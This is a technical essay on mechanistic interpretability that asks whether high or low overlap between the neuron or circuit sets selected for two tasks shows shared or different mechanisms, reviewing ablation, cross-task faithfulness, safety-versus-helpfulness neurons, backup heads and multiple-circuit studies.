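Ablation is the usual way to test whether the selected neurons matter to a task. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, scored each neuron in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction error and ignoring the sign. They then set the top 10% of neurons for each of twelve tasks to zero. The average score fell from 87.7 to 76.0 on six classification tasks and from 45.6 to 32.0 on six text-generation tasks. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered the averages only to 84.8 and 42.3. The selected neurons clearly matter, although the model kept much of its performance without them.

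A set can also include units that its task doesn't need. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, every circuit at first contained the top 2.5% of edges. Some circuits for writing out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words could also calculate its value reasonably well. The researchers suspect that writing out an expression takes fewer edges, which left room in the circuits for edges used in calculation. When they kept only as many edges as a faithfulness of 0.85 required, the circuits for writing out expressions transferred less to other tasks. A fixed cutoff can therefore create overlap between an easy task and a harder one.

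For the second premise, the baseline should account for everything the datasets share besides the ability in question. The same researchers separated calculation from vocabulary by giving the models identical expressions with different instructions. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out were not especially similar, but the circuits for calculating from digits and from number words were. Shared symbols therefore can't explain the overlap between the two calculation circuits.

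High overlap can also arise because both datasets require the same form of answer, and this explanation is hard to rule out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests whether attention heads selected on symbolic problems also matter for problems in ordinary language, and finds partial reuse. Both kinds of problem end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may contribute more to producing that answer than to weighing the evidence.

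### Two tasks with 78% of their attention heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for inferring a shared mechanism from high overlap. It compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In one, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the other, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one.

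The circuits were found by path patching. This method replaces one head's output with its output on a different prompt, lets the change reach only the model's final output or a chosen group of later heads, and measures the effect. The search started with the heads that affected the answer directly and worked backwards to earlier heads.

In the name task, early heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer the mover heads' attention away from that name, so the mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The colour task also begins with heads that detect a repeated word (the object in the question) and ends with mover heads. But its middle step uses content-gatherer heads, which direct the mover heads' attention towards the word to copy rather than away from a repeated one.

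Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, so the IoU is 0.78. Random sets of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 0.04. Besides the shared heads, the name circuit had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which makes the word it attends to less likely, and the colour circuit had three content gatherers.

As a more realistic baseline, Merullo and colleagues examined two other tasks, completing a range of years and naming a country's capital. Only 17% of the year circuit's parts were in the name circuit and 22% were in the colour circuit, while 25% of the capital circuit's parts were in both. The comparable containments for the name and colour circuits are 86% and 89%. But half or more of the parts in the year and capital circuits are MLPs, and the search on the name and colour tasks covered only attention heads. Counting only heads raises the baseline to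 between 33% and 57%. The name and colour circuits still overlap more than this baseline, but by less than the published figures suggest.

The researchers then tested whether the parts also interact in the same way. GPT2-Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours in the prompt, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

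The improvement is not very surprising, because the intervention used the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. The intervention's effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for the name task. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads evidently works in both tasks. But the inhibition heads are not among the 25 shared heads, so this evidence for a shared mechanism comes from outside the overlap.

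The two tasks therefore share a mechanism for detecting repetition and for copying a word, but they differ in how the model chooses which word to copy. The 78% overlap can't show which steps the tasks share, and it may not hold in other models. The ten most important heads for each task had five in common in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* concludes that the results prove reuse can occur, but that it shouldn't be assumed elsewhere.

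### Whether a neuron has one job

The third premise seemed doubtful for neurons until recently. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron could be on the lists for both a pet dataset and a vehicle dataset for unrelated reasons.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in several collections of text. These sentences often had an obvious theme within one collection, but the theme could be different in another. Someone who examined a shared neuron only on dataset A could therefore describe it confidently and be wrong about dataset B. The neuron may still respond to the same complicated property in every collection, but that property could look like several simple ones because each collection covers only a narrow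 range of sentences.

Two findings from late 2026 make the premise more plausible. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 1,000 of the researcher's 10,000 neurons have two unrelated jobs and the rest have one, for 11,000 jobs in total. If each dataset requires 100 jobs chosen at random, on average only about 0.2 neurons would make both lists by doing one job on dataset A and the other on dataset B. Such coincidences can't explain 80 shared neurons, or even 25. A defender of the inference can reasonably say that when overlap is far above a good baseline, most of the shared neurons probably do the same thing on both datasets.

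This defence has some limits. A neuron whose activation is mostly positive on one dataset and mostly negative on the other may have a different function on each, so the researcher needs to check the sign. A neuron that contributes one concept at a time could also contribute different concepts on different texts. Even a neuron with a single function can serve two mechanisms. The neuron that promotes "John" does so for two unrelated facts, which the model may retrieve in different ways.

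### Checking the jobs of shared neurons

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests the third premise directly. The researchers took neurons in Llama-3-8B that mattered for arithmetic in all three formats (symbols, code and word problems). They labelled each neuron separately for each format, based on the problems that activated it most. One label marks neurons that respond when an operand is in a certain range, and another marks neurons that promote results with a certain remainder. A neuron can have several labels.

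| Operation | Neurons with identical labels in all three formats | Mean IoU between a neuron's labels in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.75 |

The two columns are compatible. If a neuron has two labels in the symbol format and the same two plus a third in the code format, its labels don't match exactly but have an IoU of 0.67. Most shared neurons seem to have similar but not identical roles in the three formats. The labels are also broad, so a neuron that responds to small operands in one format and large ones in another would be labeled "operand range" in both.

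Ablating the shared neurons together sharply reduced faithfulness, while ablating equally many random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and ablating all other neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Attention heads and earlier layers remained intact, so the result concerns the last stage of the calculation.

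In another experiment, the researchers took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. For multiplication it corrected 80–85%, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from using a different circuit.

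However, many of these neurons respond to properties of the result, so copying their activations from a run that produced the right answer may just insert that answer. The experiment is good evidence that the rest of the model uses these neurons' output in the same way in both formats, but weaker evidence that the model works out the answer in the same way.

### Safety and helpfulness neurons

Two behaviours can depend on the same neurons and still conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024) studied three models of about 7 billion parameters that they had trained to follow instructions. They then trained one copy of each model to avoid harmful answers and another to be helpful. This later training only rescaled activations in the MLPs and left the original weights unchanged, so a neuron's label referred to the same neuron in every copy.

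One study scored each neuron by how much further training changed its activation, and took the top 20,000 as safety neurons. Five training runs with different random seeds gave sets with more than 95% overlap. The safety and helpfulness sets shared about 15,000 neurons. If each set had 20,000, their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6, compared with about 0.03 by chance in Llama 2.

Chen and colleagues then let one copy write answers while they replaced the activations of the shared neurons, token by token, with those of the other copy. The table shows how scores for harmfulness and helpfulness changed:

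| Model | Safety-trained copy with helpful activations | Helpfulness-trained copy with safe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral | harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma | harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

In every case, the shared neurons affected both behaviours, and improving one behaviour made the other worse. The researchers see this as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. In their view, the two goals require different activations from the same neurons.

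The score squares the change in activation, which hides its direction. A neuron that becomes more active with safety training and less active with helpfulness training can therefore be in both sets. In one sense each neuron keeps the same function, because it still adds the same pattern to the residual stream. But the model activates it in different circumstances or to a different degree, and a mechanism includes what activates each part.

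The experiment also replaced the activations of all 15,000 neurons together. Some of them might mainly affect safety and others helpfulness, in which case the IoU would overstate how much the two behaviours have in common. Replacing smaller groups separately would show whether the same neurons cause both changes.

### Running one task with another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness tests the fourth premise more directly than overlap does. To test task B's circuit on task A, researchers run the model on a prompt from task A and keep the activations along the edges in B's circuit. Along all other edges, they substitute activations from a corrupted version of the same prompt, such as one with "key" in place of "keys". Cross-task faithfulness is the score with B's circuit minus the score on the corrupted prompt, divided by the full model's score minus the score on the corrupted prompt. Researchers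 often divide the result by the faithfulness of A's own circuit. If the score on task A is 4 for the full model, 0 for the corrupted prompt, 3.6 with A's circuit and 1.8 with B's, faithfulness is 0.9 for A's circuit and 0.45 for B's, and the adjusted value is 0.5. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* warns that a small denominator in either step can make transfer look much stronger than it is, so researchers should also report the unadjusted values.

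Hanna and colleagues used this test to measure how well overlap predicts transfer in GPT-2 small. They needed at least some circuits to transfer, so they added three tasks that resembled the original six. Two were versions of the task of continuing with a larger number, using prices and number sequences instead of years. The third reversed the capital-city task, so the model had to name the capital of a given country. For each of the nine tasks, they used the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

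| Tasks | Component IoU | Edge IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the larger-number task | at least 0.6 | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
| Country from capital, capital from country | high | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
| Country from capital, category of a word | 0.58 | lower | 0.61 in one direction, 0.2 in the other |
| Most other pairs | 0.25 or more | often 0.05–0.15 | near 0 |

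Across all pairs, faithfulness correlated with both component overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83). Component overlap explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap did not raise this figure. These results appear to strongly support inferring a shared mechanism from high overlap.

Most of the 36 pairs of tasks had low overlap and almost no transfer, while a few closely related pairs had high overlap and high transfer. Two such groups produce a high correlation between overlap and transfer even if overlap doesn't predict transfer within either group. Hanna and colleagues similarly say that the interesting cases are those with moderate overlap.

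The third row of the table is an example of such a case. One task is to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" by naming the category a word belongs to, and the other is to name the country for a given capital. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. IoU is the same in both directions, so the best prediction from it for this pair would be about 0.4, which is off by about 0.2 each way. Two versions of the larger-number task had a component IoU of 0.64, almost the same as this pair's, and their circuits transferred well in both directions.

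The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it also worked moderately well for subject–verb agreement and for predicting gendered pronouns. Size could explain much of this, since a circuit that included the whole model would be perfectly faithful on every task. Cross-task faithfulness therefore needs a control for size, as containment does. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* controls for size by comparing the heads selected on symbolic problems with an equal number selected on the ordinary-language problems themselves.

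Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should test faithfulness across tasks and examine what the components do on each task, instead of relying on overlap.

### High overlap with weak transfer

Mondorf and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between overlap and transfer in a small model they trained to edit strings. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last characters, and moving its first character to the end overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42. In each of these pairs, the larger circuit contained about 60% of the smaller one. Yet these three circuits transferred less well than the others. The swap circuit reversed strings correctly only 27% of the time, compared with up to 96% for the reversal circuit.

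All three operations rearrange characters, so the circuits may share neurons that move text and differ in the neurons that determine the new order. If so, the overlap reflects a real similarity between the tasks, but the unshared neurons control which operation the model performs.

Some of the failure to transfer could come from the method. Mondorf and colleagues replaced each ablated neuron's activation with its average on the task the circuit came from. So when they tested the swap circuit on reversing, the ablated neurons had activations typical of swapping, which could push the model towards the wrong operation. Hanna and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the replacement activations from the task being tested.

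Transfer between tasks can look too strong when it is averaged over the whole output. In one experiment, a circuit for copying a string was tested on swapping the string's first and last characters. Its faithfulness was 0.64 averaged over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different characters. The swap leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so a circuit that only copies will get most of the output right. Researchers who compare two tasks should therefore measure transfer where the right answers differ.

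A circuit may not perform a task well even if it contains every neuron of a circuit that does. Mondorf and colleagues combined all the neurons from the swap and reverse circuits. The combined circuit reversed strings correctly 45% of the time, less than half as often as the reverse circuit alone. The extra neurons may interfere with reversing, or the replacement activations may have favoured swapping. Combining the repeat and reverse circuits, however, produced one that could repeat just the last character with 78% accuracy, although neither circuit could do this alone.

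### Overlap and generalization

If two tasks share a mechanism, a model that learns one should improve on the other. Leng and Xiong tested this by training only selected neurons on some tasks and measuring performance on others. Training more neurons improved performance on the new tasks, but it also increased the overlap between the trained neurons and the new tasks' own sets. To separate these effects, they kept the number of trained neurons constant and varied the overlap.

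Performance on the new tasks rose with the overlap in every combination tested, by between 1.3 and 2.8 points. With 10% of the neurons trained on classification tasks, for example, raising the overlap from 10% to 100% increased the average score on three new classification tasks from 80.2 to 82.2. But the untrained model averaged 52.4 on those tasks, so training with 10% overlap already produced nearly all of the improvement. Overlap therefore accounts for little of the generalization in this experiment.

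The direction of training mattered much more. When Leng and Xiong selected 70% of the neurons, the sets for classification and text-generation tasks had an IoU above 0.8. Training on text generation improved performance on new classification tasks, but training on classification left performance on new text-generation tasks about the same. They suggest that classification is easier because the model has to produce only a label, and they acknowledge that overlap doesn't guarantee generalization.

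In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues found a stronger relationship without any training. They gave 13 models additions and subtractions written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. For each format, they selected the 1% of neurons with the highest attribution patching scores. They based the scores on the answers the models actually gave, because scores based on the correct answer would identify neurons that could produce it, even when the model was using others.

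| Format | Median accuracy | Mean IoU with the set for digits | Correlation between IoU and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The IoU for English is almost the same as for the researcher's original two lists. It is nearly 30 times the value expected by chance, but the models still got most of the English problems wrong.

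The correlations across models could arise because more capable models have both higher accuracy and more overlap. Results for individual problems within one model avoid this difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the set for digits. The model almost always answered wrongly when the total was low, and was more likely to be right when it was high, though it still often failed. They confirmed the pattern by patching the neurons' activations.

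The researchers therefore conclude that their measure predicts failure more reliably than success. Using the neurons for digits seems nearly necessary for solving a problem written in words, but it isn't sufficient. For instance, the model might misread a number word and then use those neurons to add the wrong numbers. The researchers also say they can't tell from the shared neurons which computation the model performs.

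### Tests that complete the inference

If the first two premises hold, we can conclude from high overlap that many of the same units affect both behaviours. Changing those units to edit one behaviour will therefore probably affect the other too. We can't tell from the overlap whether that side effect will be good or bad, as with the safety and helpfulness neurons.

To go further, the researcher with 80 shared neurons could run these tests:

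| Test | Result that supports a shared mechanism | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate only the 80 shared neurons | Large losses on both datasets | Little effect on one of them |
| Ablate only the 20 unshared neurons on each list | Small losses | Losses as large as from the shared neurons |
| Find what activates each shared neuron, and which outputs it promotes, on each dataset | The same description on both | Unrelated descriptions or opposite signs |
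| Compare the edges into, out of and between the shared neurons | Mostly the same edges | Mostly different edges |
| Run each dataset with the other's circuit, at equal sizes | High faithfulness in both directions | Low faithfulness in one or both |
| Copy the shared neurons' activations from one dataset into a run on the other | The output changes as their supposed job predicts | An unrelated change |

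The first two tests need only a few runs of the model on each dataset, so they are a good place to start. She should repeat them with random neurons from the same layers, because removing any 80 neurons may hurt the model's performance. If the 20 unshared neurons matter as much as the 80 shared ones, the IoU of 0.67 greatly overstates what the datasets have in common.

For the activation test, she should choose pairs of inputs with different right answers. In arithmetic, she could copy activations from 12 + 5 in digits into a run on "twenty plus three". If the model then answers 17, the shared neurons carry the result in both formats. To test whether they also compute it the same way, she could copy only the activations of neurons that respond to the first operand. An answer of 15 would mean the model had combined the 12 from one format with the 3 from the other.

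The tests may give different results for different parts of the process. A researcher can then say which steps the two datasets share, as Merullo and colleagues did for detecting repetition and copying a word.

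## Does low overlap show different mechanisms?

The researcher's original two lists have only 25 neurons in common, for an IoU of 0.14. She might conclude that the model handles the two datasets by different mechanisms. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. If the mechanism were the same, the method would select the same neurons on both datasets.
2. Neither set size nor sampling noise explains the gap.
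3. No other neurons could fill the same role as the selected ones.

Her lists are the same length, so set size doesn't explain the low overlap, and she can measure sampling noise by drawing fresh samples. Substitutes are harder to rule out, because a list contains no information about the neurons the method left out. A model could use the same 175 neurons on both datasets while the method picks a different 100 each time. The hallucination classifiers, for example, worked across two question sets that had no selected neuron in common.

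### One task and 75 circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether low overlap shows different mechanisms, using a task where there is little reason to expect them. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model should continue with the target. Because the words are unrelated, the model only has to find the earlier copy of the five words and repeat the word that followed.

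The researchers varied how common the words were. They counted how often each word appears in the Pythia models' training text, then drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands. Words in the rarest band occur about 1 to 4 times per million tokens, and those in the most common band about 54 to 186 times. All four bands had the same mix of word lengths and contained only lowercase words. A control condition drew words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often.

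For each of five Pythia models and each of the five conditions, they drew three separate datasets and extracted a circuit using each one, which gave 75 circuits. Their extraction method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces the activation along an edge with the activation from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC drops the edge permanently.

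Every circuit performed better than 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and removing a circuit reduced its model's accuracy to below 0.5%. The table gives the average edge IoU, along with the circuits' accuracy on their own band and on the others.

| Model | IoU within a band | IoU between bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
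| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands have an IoU of 0.366, while circuits from the same band have an IoU of 0.385. In every model, the overlap between bands is 95–97% of the overlap within them, so nearly all the disagreement also occurs when the band stays the same. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

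A small difference between bands remains, and its confidence interval excludes zero in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also larger than those for common words. In the 1.4B model, they contain 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. That size difference limits the IoU to about 0.78, so it can't alone explain a value of 0.366.

### Running a circuit on another band

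If the bands had different mechanisms, each circuit should work much better on its own band. On average, the circuits lost only 2 or 3 percentage points on other bands, but the losses were asymmetric. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

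They also sorted the edges by the number of conditions in which they were selected. The edges common to all five conditions, which they call the universal core, alone gave only 12% accuracy in the largest model. Adding the remaining edges from one band's circuit raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by less than 3 points.

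The paper describes the added edges as specific to one band. But these gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges were probably all the edges outside the core, including those that several bands share. If so, the test was the same as running the whole circuit on another band.

The edges selected in at least three of the five conditions, called the universal core, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Removing the edges unique to one condition therefore had little effect on performance in those models. These edges were also unstable, since only 1–2% of them appeared in all three extractions for their band, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the universal core.

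The small advantage on the original band, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it comes from the replacement activations, because it almost vanished when they set ablated activations to zero. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage would have been hard to detect in them. When they used average activations instead, the advantage reached 7 points but was not significant. The bands may therefore differ slightly, but these tests can't settle whether they do.

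### Swapping activations between bands

An interchange intervention tests whether a model represents something the same way in two situations. The researchers ran a model on two prompts with different targets. They then replaced the first prompt's residual stream at the last position with the second prompt's. If rare and common words have the same internal format at that point, the model should output the second prompt's target.

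At the layer where the swap worked best, it succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Swaps worked best at a late layer in every model (layer 21 of 24 in the largest), and swaps in the first three layers never transferred the target. The model has probably already found the word by a late layer, so the swap may just insert the answer, as in the experiment with shared arithmetic neurons. This makes the swap weaker evidence about how the earlier layers find the word.

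The researchers did find one clear effect of word frequency: predictions settled later for rare words. They converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction and recorded when it settled on the final one. This happened 78–90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61–72% for common ones. They don't know why rare words take longer, but a circuit and its full model settled at nearly the same depth, so extracting the circuit did not cause the delay.

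### How extra edges hide the result

Many studies test a circuit more leniently, by keeping all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. For example, if a circuit includes the edge from head X to head Y, a lenient test also keeps the edges from X to every other later component, even though the extraction method dropped them.

The lenient test, which keeps extra edges, raised the universal core's accuracy from 12% to about 97% in the 1.4B model and by 22 points in the 70M model. By this test, the largest model's core already seems almost complete, so there is no sign that it needs further edges or that each band's circuit supplies a different but equally good selection of them. The test can also make transfer look better than it is, because the extra edges may do what the selected edges can't. Researchers who compare edges should therefore keep only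 the selected edges when they test function.

### The same comparison for verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the noun closer to the verb differs in number from the subject. They drew both nouns from the same frequency band and matched three of the bands for word length.

| Model | IoU within a band | IoU between bands | Advantage on own band |
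|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.8 points |
| 160M | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.2 points |
| 410M | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.9 points |
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.8 points |
| 1.4B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.1 points |

The IoU between bands was again close to the IoU within bands. It was higher in the 410M model, and only that model's difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

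Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger in the agreement task, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common to rare nouns than from rare to common. The asymmetry in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions for agreement, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker there than for copying.

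### What these tests could miss

The copying study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. ACDC also keeps or drops each edge for all token positions at once. If a model used the same edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, the circuits would look the same and would transfer. A separate check found small but significant differences in the positions where shared edges mattered.

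The same edge can also carry different features. A head might send one kind of information for rare words and another for common words, and neither the IoU nor the transfer test would detect the difference. All the models belong to one family, although using EAP-IG also showed no consistent advantage for a circuit's own band.

The researchers also needed to show that their tests can detect different mechanisms when these exist, so they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a table it had memorized in training.

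Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before extracting any circuits that the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge IoU | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Each test question offered the two rules' answers as choices, so guessing would give 50%. Circuits found for one rule barely worked on the other, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The IoU between rules was only 27% of the IoU within a rule, compared with at least 95% for the frequency bands in the copying task. Comparing overlap with repeatability would have given the right answer in both cases. An IoU of 0.366 or 0.211 alone would have looked low in either case.

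The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference, where one rule is in the attention heads and the other is in the MLPs. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model could be much harder to tell apart.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A model can contain several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

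The researchers also looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of the neurons in each of the 85 circuits. They found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. Knowing which neurons are in a circuit therefore isn't enough to determine what it computes, and different sets of neurons can perform the same computation.

Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller ones with unnecessary connections added, but the researchers found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow them down to one. The number of valid explanations rose with the size of the network and fell as the network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts disprove the general claim that a behaviour has only one circuit, though they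 are not a proof about language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2, on the task of naming the person who receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched for a second, penalizing reuse of the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, for an IoU of 0.041, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

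The researchers conclude that GPT-2 normally has many separate mechanisms for this task, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The other circuit evidently couldn't take over while the rest of the model's edges were present. A search for edges that work in isolation may therefore find computations that the full model doesn't perform. The example is still a strong reason for caution when interpreting low overlap, since both circuits would pass the usual tests for the same task and their IoU is close to zero.

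### Backup components

Other units may also take on a role only after an ablation. In GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss.

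Backup neurons can make a method select different units on two datasets. Suppose neuron P does a job, and neuron Q takes over if P is missing. Ablating either one alone lowers the score by at most 0.2, but ablating both lowers it by 3. If a method tests edges or neurons one at a time and drops those whose removal lowers the score by less than 0.5, it will drop whichever of P and Q it tests first and keep the other. A slight difference in the data or the order of testing could lead it to drop P on one dataset and Q on the other. The two lists would then have an IoU of 0, although the intact model uses P on both datasets.

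A completely dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, so no score computed there can distinguish it from an irrelevant unit. Gong and colleagues instead measure each head's effect before and after ablating the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking separated the backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best intact-model score they tried.

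Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are dormant. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the judgement. They varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. Most contributions followed a straight line,

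contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes without the signal and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.3, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model and 0.2 once the signal is gone. Someone who only compared the results before and after ablation might think that a backup had switched on, but the component was already working against the signal.

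Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, and all seven opposed the signal. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many apparent backups have an effect in the intact model. A ranking by absolute score could then include them, but one that favours positive scores would leave them out.

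### Different signals for different prompts

Low overlap sometimes seems to reflect a difference in computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the task of naming the recipient. Some prompts mention the recipient first ("Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave a snack to"), and others mention the giver first ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to"). The prompts also use 15 different wordings.

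They recorded the signal that each component sends to a later attention head, which is the direction in the residual stream that makes the head attend to a particular token. Two circuits shared an item only if both the edge and its signal's direction matched. When they grouped the circuits by IoU, GPT-2's circuits formed two clear groups based on the order of the names, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits instead formed smaller groups based on wording.

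The same name mover head copied the answer in both of GPT-2's groups, but it received very different signals. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to this mark. When the recipient came first, the model relied on more general cues about parallel structure. Comparing only the components would have counted the name mover as shared and missed this difference.

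A similar pattern appeared in a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals partly depended on the language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a low IoU alone, because Franco and colleagues describe what changes and where. But a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had descriptions that passed a test of whether they were better than chance. The researchers also did not run one group's circuit on the other group's prompts, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 needs the different signals or could use either kind for both orders.

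### The same repeated text from two kinds of prompt

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two kinds of prompt that cause this. They gave Pythia-1.4B the beginnings of 16,000 human-written texts and kept the "natural" prompts that led to repetition. For each one, they made a "copying" prompt that contained only the repeated phrase, written twice. The model continued both prompts with exactly the same phrase.

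The model's confidence was high from the start after natural prompts, but after copying prompts it began low and rose sharply once the phrase had appeared twice. Estimates of how much each attention head favoured continuing the loop showed that two heads were important in both situations and others in only one. After natural prompts, many heads contributed a little and none clearly opposed the repetition, whereas after copying prompts most heads had little effect and a few opposed it.

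When the researchers added randomness to the model's choice of each word, it usually kept repeating the original phrase if the prompt was a copying prompt with several repetitions. After natural prompts, it still tended to repeat itself, but often with a different phrase. If the same computation produced both kinds of repetition, the randomness should have affected them more similarly.

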